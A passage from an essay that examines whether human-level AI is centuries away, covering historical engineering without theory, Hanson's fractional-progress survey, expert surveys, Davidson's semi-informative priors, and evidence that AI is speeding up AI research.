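The temperatures are in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 373 K (100°C) and a condenser at 303 K (30°C), the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Nobody could have designed Newcomen's valve from this formula, but engineers can use it to see how much more they can hope to gain, and that hotter steam will help.

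In VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, the AI ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert objects to LeCun's argument on the grounds that engineers in such cases were building on natural science. The objection is fair, because Newcomen did have some science to build on. People already knew about air pressure, and in 1690 Denis Papin had described lifting a 60-pound weight by condensing steam under a piston. But Newcomen had no theory of heat, which he would have needed to explain how much work his engine could do. AI engineers are in a similar position, with calculus, statistics and computer science to build on but no theory of intelligence.

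### Aeroplanes and the theory of lift

The aeroplane is a less clear-cut example, because the theory was already on its way. When the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, they relied on a formula that predicts lift without explaining it:

- lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × *C*

Here *k* is a constant for air, and *C* depends on the shape and angle of the wing. In 1901 the brothers found that the accepted value of *k*, 0.005, was much too high, and settled on about 0.0033. They measured the lift of around 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. Their 1903 aeroplane had 510 square feet of wing and flew at about 30 miles an hour through the air. With a *C* of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0033 × 510 × 30² × 0.5, or about 757 pounds of lift. The aeroplane weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. With the accepted value of *k*, the calculated lift would have been about 50% higher.

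Wilhelm Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Zhukovsky in 1906 worked out mathematically how air flowing around an idealised wing produces lift. Ludwig Prandtl published a theory for wings of realistic length in 1918. The Wrights did not need any of this work to fly in 1903, but Prandtl's theory came fifteen years after their flight rather than a century after it.

### Why nobody stumbled on the nuclear reactor

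Nuclear power came after the theory behind it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

A reactor works only if each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. If the average is 0.9, a thousand splits lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. Getting the average up to one took tens of tons of uranium and hundreds of tons of very pure graphite, in a carefully calculated arrangement. Someone without the theory would have had no reason to build such a pile, and would have got no useful power from one that was nearly good enough. A bad steam engine, by contrast, still pumps some water, so its owner can tell which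 changes improve it.

Trial and error can also fail because people try the wrong kind of thing. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn other metals into gold with chemical reactions, which cannot change one element into another. Rahimi's comparison to alchemy is therefore more serious than LeCun allowed. A list of successful inventions leaves out the projects that failed because nobody had the right theory.

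Whether engineers need a theory first depends on whether they can see partial success and whether their methods could ever work. Even if they need one, it may come soon. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Fermi's reactor was running nine years later. The current lack of a theory of intelligence is a poor reason to say that one is eons away.

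### Letting a search find the program

Machine learning makes partial success visible by turning it into a number. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what engineers have to provide: a network, some data, a task and a learning rule. The task includes a measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss. The learning rule changes each connection strength, or weight, in whichever direction reduces the loss:

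- new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how quickly the loss rises as the weight increases. Suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a single weight, which starts at 1. The only example is a 3-kilometre trip that cost $6. The loss is the square of the error, and the step size is 0.05:

1. The program predicts 1 × 3 = $3. The error is −3, so the loss is 9 and the slope is 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18.
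2. The new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−18) = 1.9. The program now predicts $5.70, and the loss is 0.09.
3. The slope is now 2 × (−0.3) × 3 = −1.8, so the next weight is 1.99. The one after that is 1.999.

The weight approaches 2, the correct fare per kilometre, though nobody gave the program that number. Engineers train large models in much the same way, with billions of weights. They write the learning rule but not the resulting program, and they can't explain its abilities by reading the weights. If that program is a theory of intelligence in Chomsky's sense, people can now produce such theories without understanding them.

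This also answers Deutsch's argument about specifications. A language model learns to predict the next word of existing texts, which already contain the right answers, so training needs no intelligent judge. Models trained this way have acquired some ability to reason without anyone having to specify it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) points out that Claude Shannon used next-letter prediction to study language in 1948, but that no theory between then and 2020 predicted that pushing this task to its extreme would produce reasoning.

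Waiting for theory has sometimes delayed the field. According to LeCun, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, although it often did in practice.

A falling loss does not guarantee that training will reach human level. Training can find only what the network can represent and what the data and task reward. Without a theory, engineers can't know in advance whether that includes everything people can do, and their methods may be unable to reach the goal, as the alchemists' were. The best evidence that they can reach it is that larger and better-trained networks have kept gaining abilities that critics said they would lack.

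### Two questions about language models

The psychologist Steven Pinker separated two questions in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). One is the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way language models do, and the other is the engineering question of whether enlarging such models is the way to build better, more human-like AI. The answers can differ, and Pinker uses the same comparison with aeroplanes as Kelly.

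Much of the evidence about language models concerns how they learn rather than what they can do. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, needed about half a trillion words of training text, which Pinker equates to about 10,000 years of continuous speech. Children speak quite well after three years. This is good evidence that GPT-3 did not learn language as children do, but weak evidence about what later models could do.

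Pinker was also sceptical about the engineering question, because he thinks "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept. He expected only "better and better gadgets", and observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. People now use its successors for both. Aaronson replied that a simulated Einstein who thought a thousand times faster would clearly count as superintelligent, so whether anyone can build such a thing is "merely" an engineering question. He accepted that the answer might still be thousands of years away. He suggested watching for original mathematical proofs by 2030, among other abilities, and AI systems had produced them by 2026.

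Theory has not caught up. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. Simon and colleagues also consider the mysteries arguably deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares language models to the steam engine, which also arrived without a science to explain it.

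The language models of 2025 and 2026 therefore refute the general claim that engineers can't build an intellectual ability until scientists can explain it, but they don't show that every remaining ability will come the same way. Deutsch, for one, thinks none of this brings human-level AI any closer. In *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Siskin summarizes one of Deutsch's talks and lists among his points that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI".

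A theory may also come from studying the machines. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes thermodynamics as arguably the first branch of physics deliberately developed to improve an existing technology. Simon and colleagues expect something similar for neural networks, which are unusually easy to study because researchers can record every weight at every step of training. If the last stretch to human level does need a theory, engineers will have many working examples to learn it from, far more capable than any Chomsky and Deutsch had.

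### Output and understanding

Many sceptics reply, as Searle did, that a system can produce the right output without understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do, and how researchers could measure its abilities better.

*Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (2025) describes how a language model solved a university thermodynamics exam almost perfectly. The teachers who gave the exam had always said that it tested whether students understood the subject, so they felt they had to admit that the model understood it too. They could instead have decided that the exam tests understanding only in people. A model trained on an enormous amount of text might pass by remembering thousands of similar problems, which few students could do.

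A machine's lack of understanding matters to the few-centuries claim only if it makes the machine perform badly, for example in unusual situations. Larson mentions a self-driving vehicle that hit a bus while avoiding a pylon. If a lack of understanding causes such failures, tests on unfamiliar tasks should reveal them, and the machine will not count as human-level until engineers fix them.

Even Deutsch allows that a machine's output could settle whether it is intelligent. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his answer to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Suppose a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing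 evidence of general intelligence, without requiring anyone to explain first how the machine worked. But human-level AI would not have to pass such a hard test, since no person has solved quantum gravity.

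## Where do estimates of one to four centuries come from?

Engineers might build intelligence without a theory of it, but without one they can't calculate how much work is left, so forecasters rely on indirect evidence. The best-known estimate of several centuries comes from asking researchers how much progress their own fields have made.

### The fractional-progress method

Hanson worked on AI at Lockheed and then NASA from 1985 to 1993. At a conference in 2012 he saw a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true, and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this impressive, given how hard the problem is. He guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in the past twenty years, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

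If a field keeps moving at the same rate, its share of the distance gives a date:

- 5% in 20 years: 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years in all, so 380 remain
- 10% in 20 years: 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years in all, so 180 remain

Hanson concluded that, at this pace, human-level AI was probably no less than a hundred years away and might take many centuries.

Over the next five years he put the same question to other experts he met, about fifteen in all. He wanted them to judge their field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever has gone well. Most said 5 to 10%, but some answers were very different. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, by a group that studies AI forecasts, lists them all. These are some of them, with the wait that each implies:

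| Field | Expert | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, Henry Kautz | Already past human level 20 years earlier | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 |
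| Robotics | Jeff Legault | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The forecast depends heavily on which field it is based on. Human-level AI has to match people across the range of intellectual tasks, so a strict forecast would use the slowest field, which could take 4,000 years. The estimate for the typical field is two to four centuries. Robotic grasping probably shouldn't count, since it is a manual skill.

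The answers also show how loosely experts understand the question. Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that meets a list of conditions, such as a school timetable with no clashes. Faltings and Kautz thought computers had passed human level at this twenty years earlier, while Rossi, whose field is almost the same, thought it had come only a tenth of the way. Such a large gap probably reflects different ideas of what human level meant rather than different views of what the programs could do, perhaps because people are poor at solving a timetable but good at working out which conditions matter.

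The method's main weakness is that nobody can check the guess about what fraction of the work is done, because nobody knows how much work human-level AI will take. Small changes in the guess also move the date by centuries. Guesses of 5% and 10% both mean "not very far", but they give dates 200 years apart.

### Hanson's dates

In 2017, Hanson estimated in IEEE Spectrum that human-level AI would take two to four centuries without brain emulation, which is almost exactly what survey answers of 5 to 10% imply. With emulation, he expected it within a century or so. The survey has no bearing on this shorter estimate, because copying a brain doesn't require any of the surveyed fields to reach human level.

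A few years later, when the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* gave a median date of about 2150. This is earlier than two to four centuries, but he may not have changed his mind. He thought emulation slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first, and a single date that allows for both routes should fall between his two earlier estimates.

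He had two further reasons for expecting a long wait. First, impressive demonstrations of AI had appeared every decade since 1950, and one set of them had convinced him that human-level AI was near, so he left graduate school in 1983. Second, the world paid far more for human workers than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and more for computers than for AI, whose share was very low and rising very slowly. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it.

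Income is a more objective measure of AI progress than a researcher's guess, but it may give little warning of human-level AI. If an AI can do 90% of a job but the employer still needs a person for the rest, that person keeps most of the pay until the AI can do the last 10%. AI's share of income could therefore stay low even as its abilities approach human level.

### Why veterans give later dates

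AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares Hanson's answers with those from a larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016. That survey asked people how long they had worked in their area, and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. AI Impacts assumed that each area would keep moving at its average rate so far, and that human-level AI would arrive when the median area reached human level. Counting from 2020, the median waits were:

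| Whose answers | Number of people | Median wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a single answer of 5%, given in 2012. That answer implies a total of 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

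Everyone in Hanson's survey had at least twenty years of experience, and he suggested to AI Impacts that this might explain the difference. It explains part of it, since veterans in the 2016 survey gave a much longer median than newcomers, though still less than half of Hanson's. There were only eight of these veterans, so a few different answers could have moved their median by decades.

AI Impacts offers two possible reasons why experience matters. Most of the progress may have been recent, so newcomers had seen only the fast years, while veterans averaged them with slow ones. In support of this, two-thirds of the people in the 2016 survey thought progress was speeding up. Alternatively, newcomers may have overrated the progress they had seen.

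There could also be a third reason. People may say "about 15%" when they mean "some progress, but a long way to go", however long they have worked in the field. The method would then turn the same opinion into very different dates:

- 5 years in the field: 5 ÷ 0.15 = 33 years in all, minus 5 already worked and 4 from 2016 to 2020, leaves 24
- 25 years in the field: 25 ÷ 0.15 = 167 years in all, minus 25 and 4, leaves 138

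These are very close to the actual medians for newcomers and veterans. The lengths of service are only examples, so the match doesn't prove that people answered this way, but it shows that the arithmetic could explain most of the gap. Another sign that people didn't treat the fraction as a measurement is that those who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, while those who answered for a narrower area implied 44. AI Impacts points out that this is the wrong way round if human-level machine learning includes human-level performance in every area.

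Hanson thinks veteran researchers judge AI progress more reliably than newcomers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that people with little experience see a program like AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and conclude that human-level AI is close. Many researchers in the 1960s thought the same about chess. Someone with decades in the field can list the simplifications that made the problem easier, such as fixed rules and a fully visible board.

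He also thinks that people reason better about what is close to them. Someone may readily say that they will have a happy marriage but hesitate over whether their current relationship will go well next week, because they can think of all the things that might go wrong. Similarly, a researcher who has worked on one problem for twenty years knows exactly which obstacles remain, but has only a vague theory to go on when asked about AI in general.

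This is a good reason to trust veterans about the methods they know, but a weaker one to trust them about methods that might replace those. Someone who spent twenty years writing grammar rules by hand had learned little about what a trained network could do. Hanson accepts that past experience stops being relevant if the tools and problems change enough.

### Brooks and slow technologies

Brooks also expected human-level AI to take centuries, but he didn't calculate a date. In 2017, he gave IEEE Spectrum an estimate of well over a hundred years. That estimate was partly about consciousness, which human-level AI doesn't require. He thought machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs might take 50 to 100 years.

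A year later, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks left consciousness aside and still expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. He compared it to other problems that have been slow to solve. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. That was 48 years after one of those physicists, Rainer Weiss, sketched the successful method, at a time when lasers and computers were already in wide use. Controlled nuclear fusion had been "forty years away" for more than sixty years. Chemistry took millennia to become a science, even though turning lead into gold would have made anyone rich. Brooks suspected that human-level AI was harder than any of these.

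These examples show that a problem can take a century even when people know roughly how to solve it. But Brooks chose slow examples, and he could also have chosen the nuclear reactor, which was running within a decade of Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. A forecaster needs other evidence about the difficulty of human-level AI to judge which kind of problem it resembles.

In his predictions of 1 January 2018, Brooks wrote that researchers were "less than 1% of the way there", but admitted that he had made up the percentage and could not justify it. He was right not to put it into Hanson's formula, because 1% progress in the field's first 62 years would imply 6,200 years in all, far longer than the hundreds of years he expected.

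By 2020 Brooks was usually an outlier in surveys, predicting a wait for human-level AI ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person did. *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares current AI to early aeroplanes, and human-level AI to reaching the Moon. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, but improving them could never have got anyone to the Moon, which took rockets that work on different principles. Brooks adds that if the Earth were twice as wide, chemical rockets might not be powerful enough to reach orbit, and nobody knows how strong the equivalent of gravity is for AI.

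He says he held the belief before he found the analogy. The analogy illustrates his view well, but it gives no reason to expect a wait of centuries. People landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, even though they needed a different kind of machine. The analogy also leaves out intermediate progress. One of his readers objects that work on AI, unlike work on a moon rocket, can produce useful and increasingly mind-like machines along the way.

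Brooks returned to the subject on 1 August 2026. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

- **Research:** a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Major refinements may then arrive every six months or so.
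- **Hype:** an obscure idea can start appearing daily in the business press very quickly, and disappear again when the next one comes along.
- **Deployment:** even software typically takes 20 years or more to come into wide use, and hardware takes longer. Brooks saw a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. In 2026 the driverless cars in San Francisco were still a tiny fraction of the city's traffic.
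- **Reshaping the economy:** technologies such as electricity and container shipping took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do this.

The essay gives no date for human-level AI, and most of it is about what happens after a technology exists. The few-centuries claim would be true once a machine matched people in a laboratory, which could be decades before it changed the economy, so only the first time scale matters here. If human-level AI needed five new ideas, developed one after another, research would take 50 to 100 years at Brooks's usual speed. But he doesn't say how many ideas are missing, and researchers might work on several at once.

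Brooks does still give some earliest dates. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he kept his predictions that before 2048 no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, and that before 2050 none will understand its own existence as well as a six-year-old understands people.

### Asking experts for a date

The simplest way to forecast human-level AI is to ask experts when they expect it. Most surveys that do this produce estimates measured in decades.

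The oldest source is a 1972 survey of computer scientists, which Donald Michie reported in 1973. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, even though early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism. Respondents chose from only about five options, so some who said fifty years may have had thirty-five in mind. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote very little about how the poll worked.

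Later surveys mostly gave 30 to 40 years. Muehlhauser noticed in 2016 that the median forecast had been getting later by about a year every year. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because 10 seems like the soonest anyone could reasonably expect it and more than 50 seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. If he is right, someone who answers 40 years may mean little more than "I don't know". He himself gave a 70% chance that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 120 years.

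Other results support this suspicion. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey whose results were close to those from 2016. But people who answered both surveys moved their combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, despite three years of progress.

AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. The 2023 survey, conducted after the release of ChatGPT, put that date at 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that individual answers in 2023 still ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away.

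Turning such different answers into one date takes some judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to draw a curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The average is 35%, but the median is 10%. For the 2016 survey, taking the median of the years in which people's curves reach 50% gives 2056, while averaging their probabilities gives 2061.

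A newer survey asked about something easier to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that a model would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events, said 2028, and the public said 2037. Software is only one kind of intellectual work, so these dates are not forecasts of human-level AI, but they can be checked well within a century.

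### Every task or every job

The same surveys can also produce a wait of about a century, if they ask about jobs instead of tasks. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions are about what machines could do, so neither requires employers to have adopted them. The even-odds dates were:

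| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation better, and the two dates should be almost the same. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual was inconsistent. But the groups were similar, and 69 years is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

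A more specific question in 2023 got even stranger answers. According to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher gave AI a 25% chance of outperforming people at every task by the early 2030s but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though an AI that could do every task could also do that job.

Hanson uses this kind of inconsistency to argue against the earlier dates. "Every task" is abstract, whereas "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons, plumbers and teachers, and of everything a machine would have to get right. He thinks the later date is more realistic because people reached it by thinking about details.

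But thinking about details can also mislead. Someone asked about a surgeon may imagine patients refusing to let a robot operate on them, even though under the definition, such refusals don't count. People may also imagine engineers automating one occupation after another, when a single machine that could learn any job would automate them all at about the same time. The surveys therefore don't support either date very strongly, but they do show that changing a few words in the question can shift a researcher's estimate for human-level AI between a few decades and about a century.

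Both definitions are also stricter than human-level AI, which only has to match an average person at intellectual tasks, so even someone who trusts the later dates should expect human-level AI sooner.

### An estimate from ignorance

Another approach is to ignore expert opinion and start from how long people have already tried to build human-level AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began. Once a year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built human-level AI yet. Davidson asks what this person should expect.

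Davidson starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the rule gives a chance of success in the next year of 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of years of research without success. Its estimates are sensible after many years but absurd at the beginning. In 1956, it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

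He therefore replaces Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2 with a lower one, 1/*N*. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next year is then:

- chance next year = 1/(*N* + *n*)

Suppose the first year's chance was 1 in 300, and 70 years have failed, from 1956 to 2026:

1. The chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 70) = 1/370, so the chance of failure is 369/370.
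2. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 370/371, then 371/372, and so on.
3. Multiplying these together cancels everything except the first top number and the last bottom number. The chance that the next *m* years all fail is 369/(369 + *m*).
4. This equals one-half when *m* is 369. So even odds of success take another 369 years, until 2395.

The same calculation with other starting chances gives:

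| Chance of success in the first year | Further years until even odds | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 169 | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 369 | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,069 | 3095 |

The first two waits are very similar to Hanson's 180 and 380 years, but they don't confirm his estimate, because they mostly reflect the guessed first-year chance. With a guess of 1 in 300, the model's wait for even odds of success was already 299 years before anyone had tried. Seventy years of failure only lowered the yearly chance to 1 in 370, which lengthened the wait to nearly four centuries.

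The result therefore depends almost entirely on the starting chance. Davidson chose his by thinking about similar projects, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and called the choice highly subjective.

The year 2395 is not his own forecast either. He combined several versions of the model, including some that measure effort in researchers or computing power, both of which have grown quickly, instead of in years. He also gave some weight to the possibility that human-level AI is impossible. His central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1 to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5 to 35%). These figures are for a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is also harder than matching an average person.

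Davidson deliberately leaves out of his model evidence about how close AI is to human level and how fast it is getting closer. The person in isolation doesn't know whether the machines of 2026 can barely add or can prove new theorems. Davidson acknowledges that some people will consider the omitted evidence the most important. In 2021 he thought it made success in the next few years less likely than his model implied, because the best AI was nowhere near human level. The AI of late 2026 gives good reason to adjust the estimate in the other direction.

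Hanson objects to assuming a constant chance each year. If human-level AI is about 200 years away and could arrive in a single leap at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 10% over twenty years. But he thinks innovation mostly consists of many small improvements. In that case, progress over two centuries would be fairly steady, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than expected, and there would be almost no chance of success in the first twenty years. Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic, but argues that his results depend much more on the starting chance than on this assumption.

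### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters instead list everything that has to happen before human-level AI arrives, estimate the chance of each step, and multiply the chances together. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this method to estimate the chance that AI could do people's jobs cheaply by 2043. They listed ten steps, from inventing the right algorithms to avoiding a major war, and got 0.4%.

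Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The problem is that long lists almost always give small answers:

- ten steps at 60% each: 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6%
- ten steps at 80% each: 0.8¹⁰ = 11%
- ten steps at 90% each: 0.9¹⁰ = 35%

Multiplying the probabilities of many required steps tends to make the total too low, a bias critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Few people feel comfortable calling a future event 98% likely, so each step they add lowers the total, even if the step is almost certain. They also tend to forget that success at the early steps often makes the later ones more likely. If engineers had already invented human-level algorithms, investors would be desperate to build more chips, so a chip shortage would be less likely than it seems today. A list of required steps can also leave out other routes. For example, cheap robots are essential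 for automating a warehouse but not for writing software.

Davidson also tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, but the forecaster doesn't know how many they have already completed. This model gave a much lower chance of success in the early years than his main model did. After a few decades, the two models' estimates of the chance of success in the next year were within a factor of two of each other, because by then only one step might be left. The need for many steps is a good reason to doubt that a new field will succeed quickly, but it is a weaker reason for doubt about AI, where researchers have been working through the steps for seventy years.

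The few-centuries claim could be true even if the estimate of 0.4% by 2043 is correct. Several of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps require avoiding wars, pandemics and restrictive laws, which the claim sets aside as defeaters. Most of the others require doing something by 2043, and engineers who missed that date would still have centuries to finish.

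## What must stay true for such an estimate to hold?

Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries holds only if progress continues at the same speed and people remain able and willing to do the research. If these assumptions fail, human-level AI could arrive much sooner, much later, or never.

### If progress speeds up or slows down

Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At the same speed it needs another 380. If its speed doubles every twenty years instead, it covers:

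- 10% in the next twenty years, making 15% in all
- 20% in the twenty years after that, making 35%
- 40% in the following twenty, making 75%
- 4% a year from then on, so the last 25% takes about six years

If the field covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in its first twenty years and keeps that speed, the rest will take 380 years. If the speed instead doubles every twenty years, the wait falls to about 66 years. A slowdown can throw the forecast off even more. If the speed halves every twenty years, the field covers another 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, and never gets past 10%.

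| What happens to the speed | Years left if the field has covered 5% | Years left if it has covered 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 20 years | Never arrives | Never arrives |
| Stays the same | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles once, now | 190 | 90 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 66 | 48 |

Assuming that 5% of the distance has been covered so far, rather than 10%, changes the date by 200 years at a constant speed but by only 18 years if the speed keeps doubling. The estimate therefore depends less on the fraction covered than on whether progress is accelerating, and experts disagreed about that. Of those in Hanson's survey who gave an opinion, 44% thought progress was speeding up, compared with two-thirds in the 2016 survey.

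### The resources behind past progress

In the twenty years that Hanson's experts were judging, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If progress depended on that growth, keeping up the same speed for centuries would take the same growth for centuries. For the 372 years that AI Impacts derived from Hanson's survey, the sum is (rounding down):

- computing power per dollar, growing tenfold every 7.7 years: 372 ÷ 7.7 = 48 powers of ten
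- spending, growing with the world economy at 3.5% a year: 5 powers of ten
- both together: 53 powers of ten
- starting from the 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3: 10²³ × 10⁵³ = 10⁷⁶ operations

That is 10³⁵ times Cotra's estimate for all the animal brains in evolutionary history. It is also physically impossible for an ordinary computer on Earth. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and ordinary computers erase at least one bit in each operation. All the sunlight that has reached the Earth in 4.5 billion years would power about 10⁵⁵ operations at that minimum.

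The estimate's assumptions therefore can't all be true. Computing power may stop growing long before then, which could slow progress. Or people may reach human-level AI with far less computing power, in which case the remaining 95% will go faster than the first 5% did.

Savings behave in the second way. Suppose someone invests $1,000 at 7% a year and wants a million. After 68 years they have $100,000, a tenth of the target. By Hanson's method they would need another 612 years, but they need only 34. Animal intelligence may be similar. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and more than 99% of evolutionary history had passed before chimpanzees appeared. Yet few experts would say that an AI as capable as a chimpanzee was 99%, or even 90%, of the way to human level.

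In other writing, Hanson suggests that better algorithms may come largely from better hardware, because researchers can then try ideas that used to require too much computing power. He also measures the wait in doublings of the world economy, of which there would be about twenty in three centuries if it doubled every fifteen years. On this view, exponentially growing resources produce steady progress because each doubling brings roughly the same small gain.

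This explains why the speed could have been constant so far, but it still implies that engineers need vastly more computing power than evolution did. Neural networks have gained a lot from larger training runs, so it is hard to avoid this implication by denying that computing power was ever the obstacle. That denial is still coherent, since researchers might not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computing power. If so, the estimate would depend on how quickly people have ideas. The objection about computing power leaves little reason to extend the past speed for 372 years, although it does not give a better date.

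### If AI does the research

The experts in Hanson's survey were judging fields in which people did nearly all the research. AI now does some of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much difference this makes at one company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

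Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by an index that combines scores on many tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. The change may have begun to matter some months earlier. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

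The size of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. AI also could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

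There is also a reason why the speed-up might not continue. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

- speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

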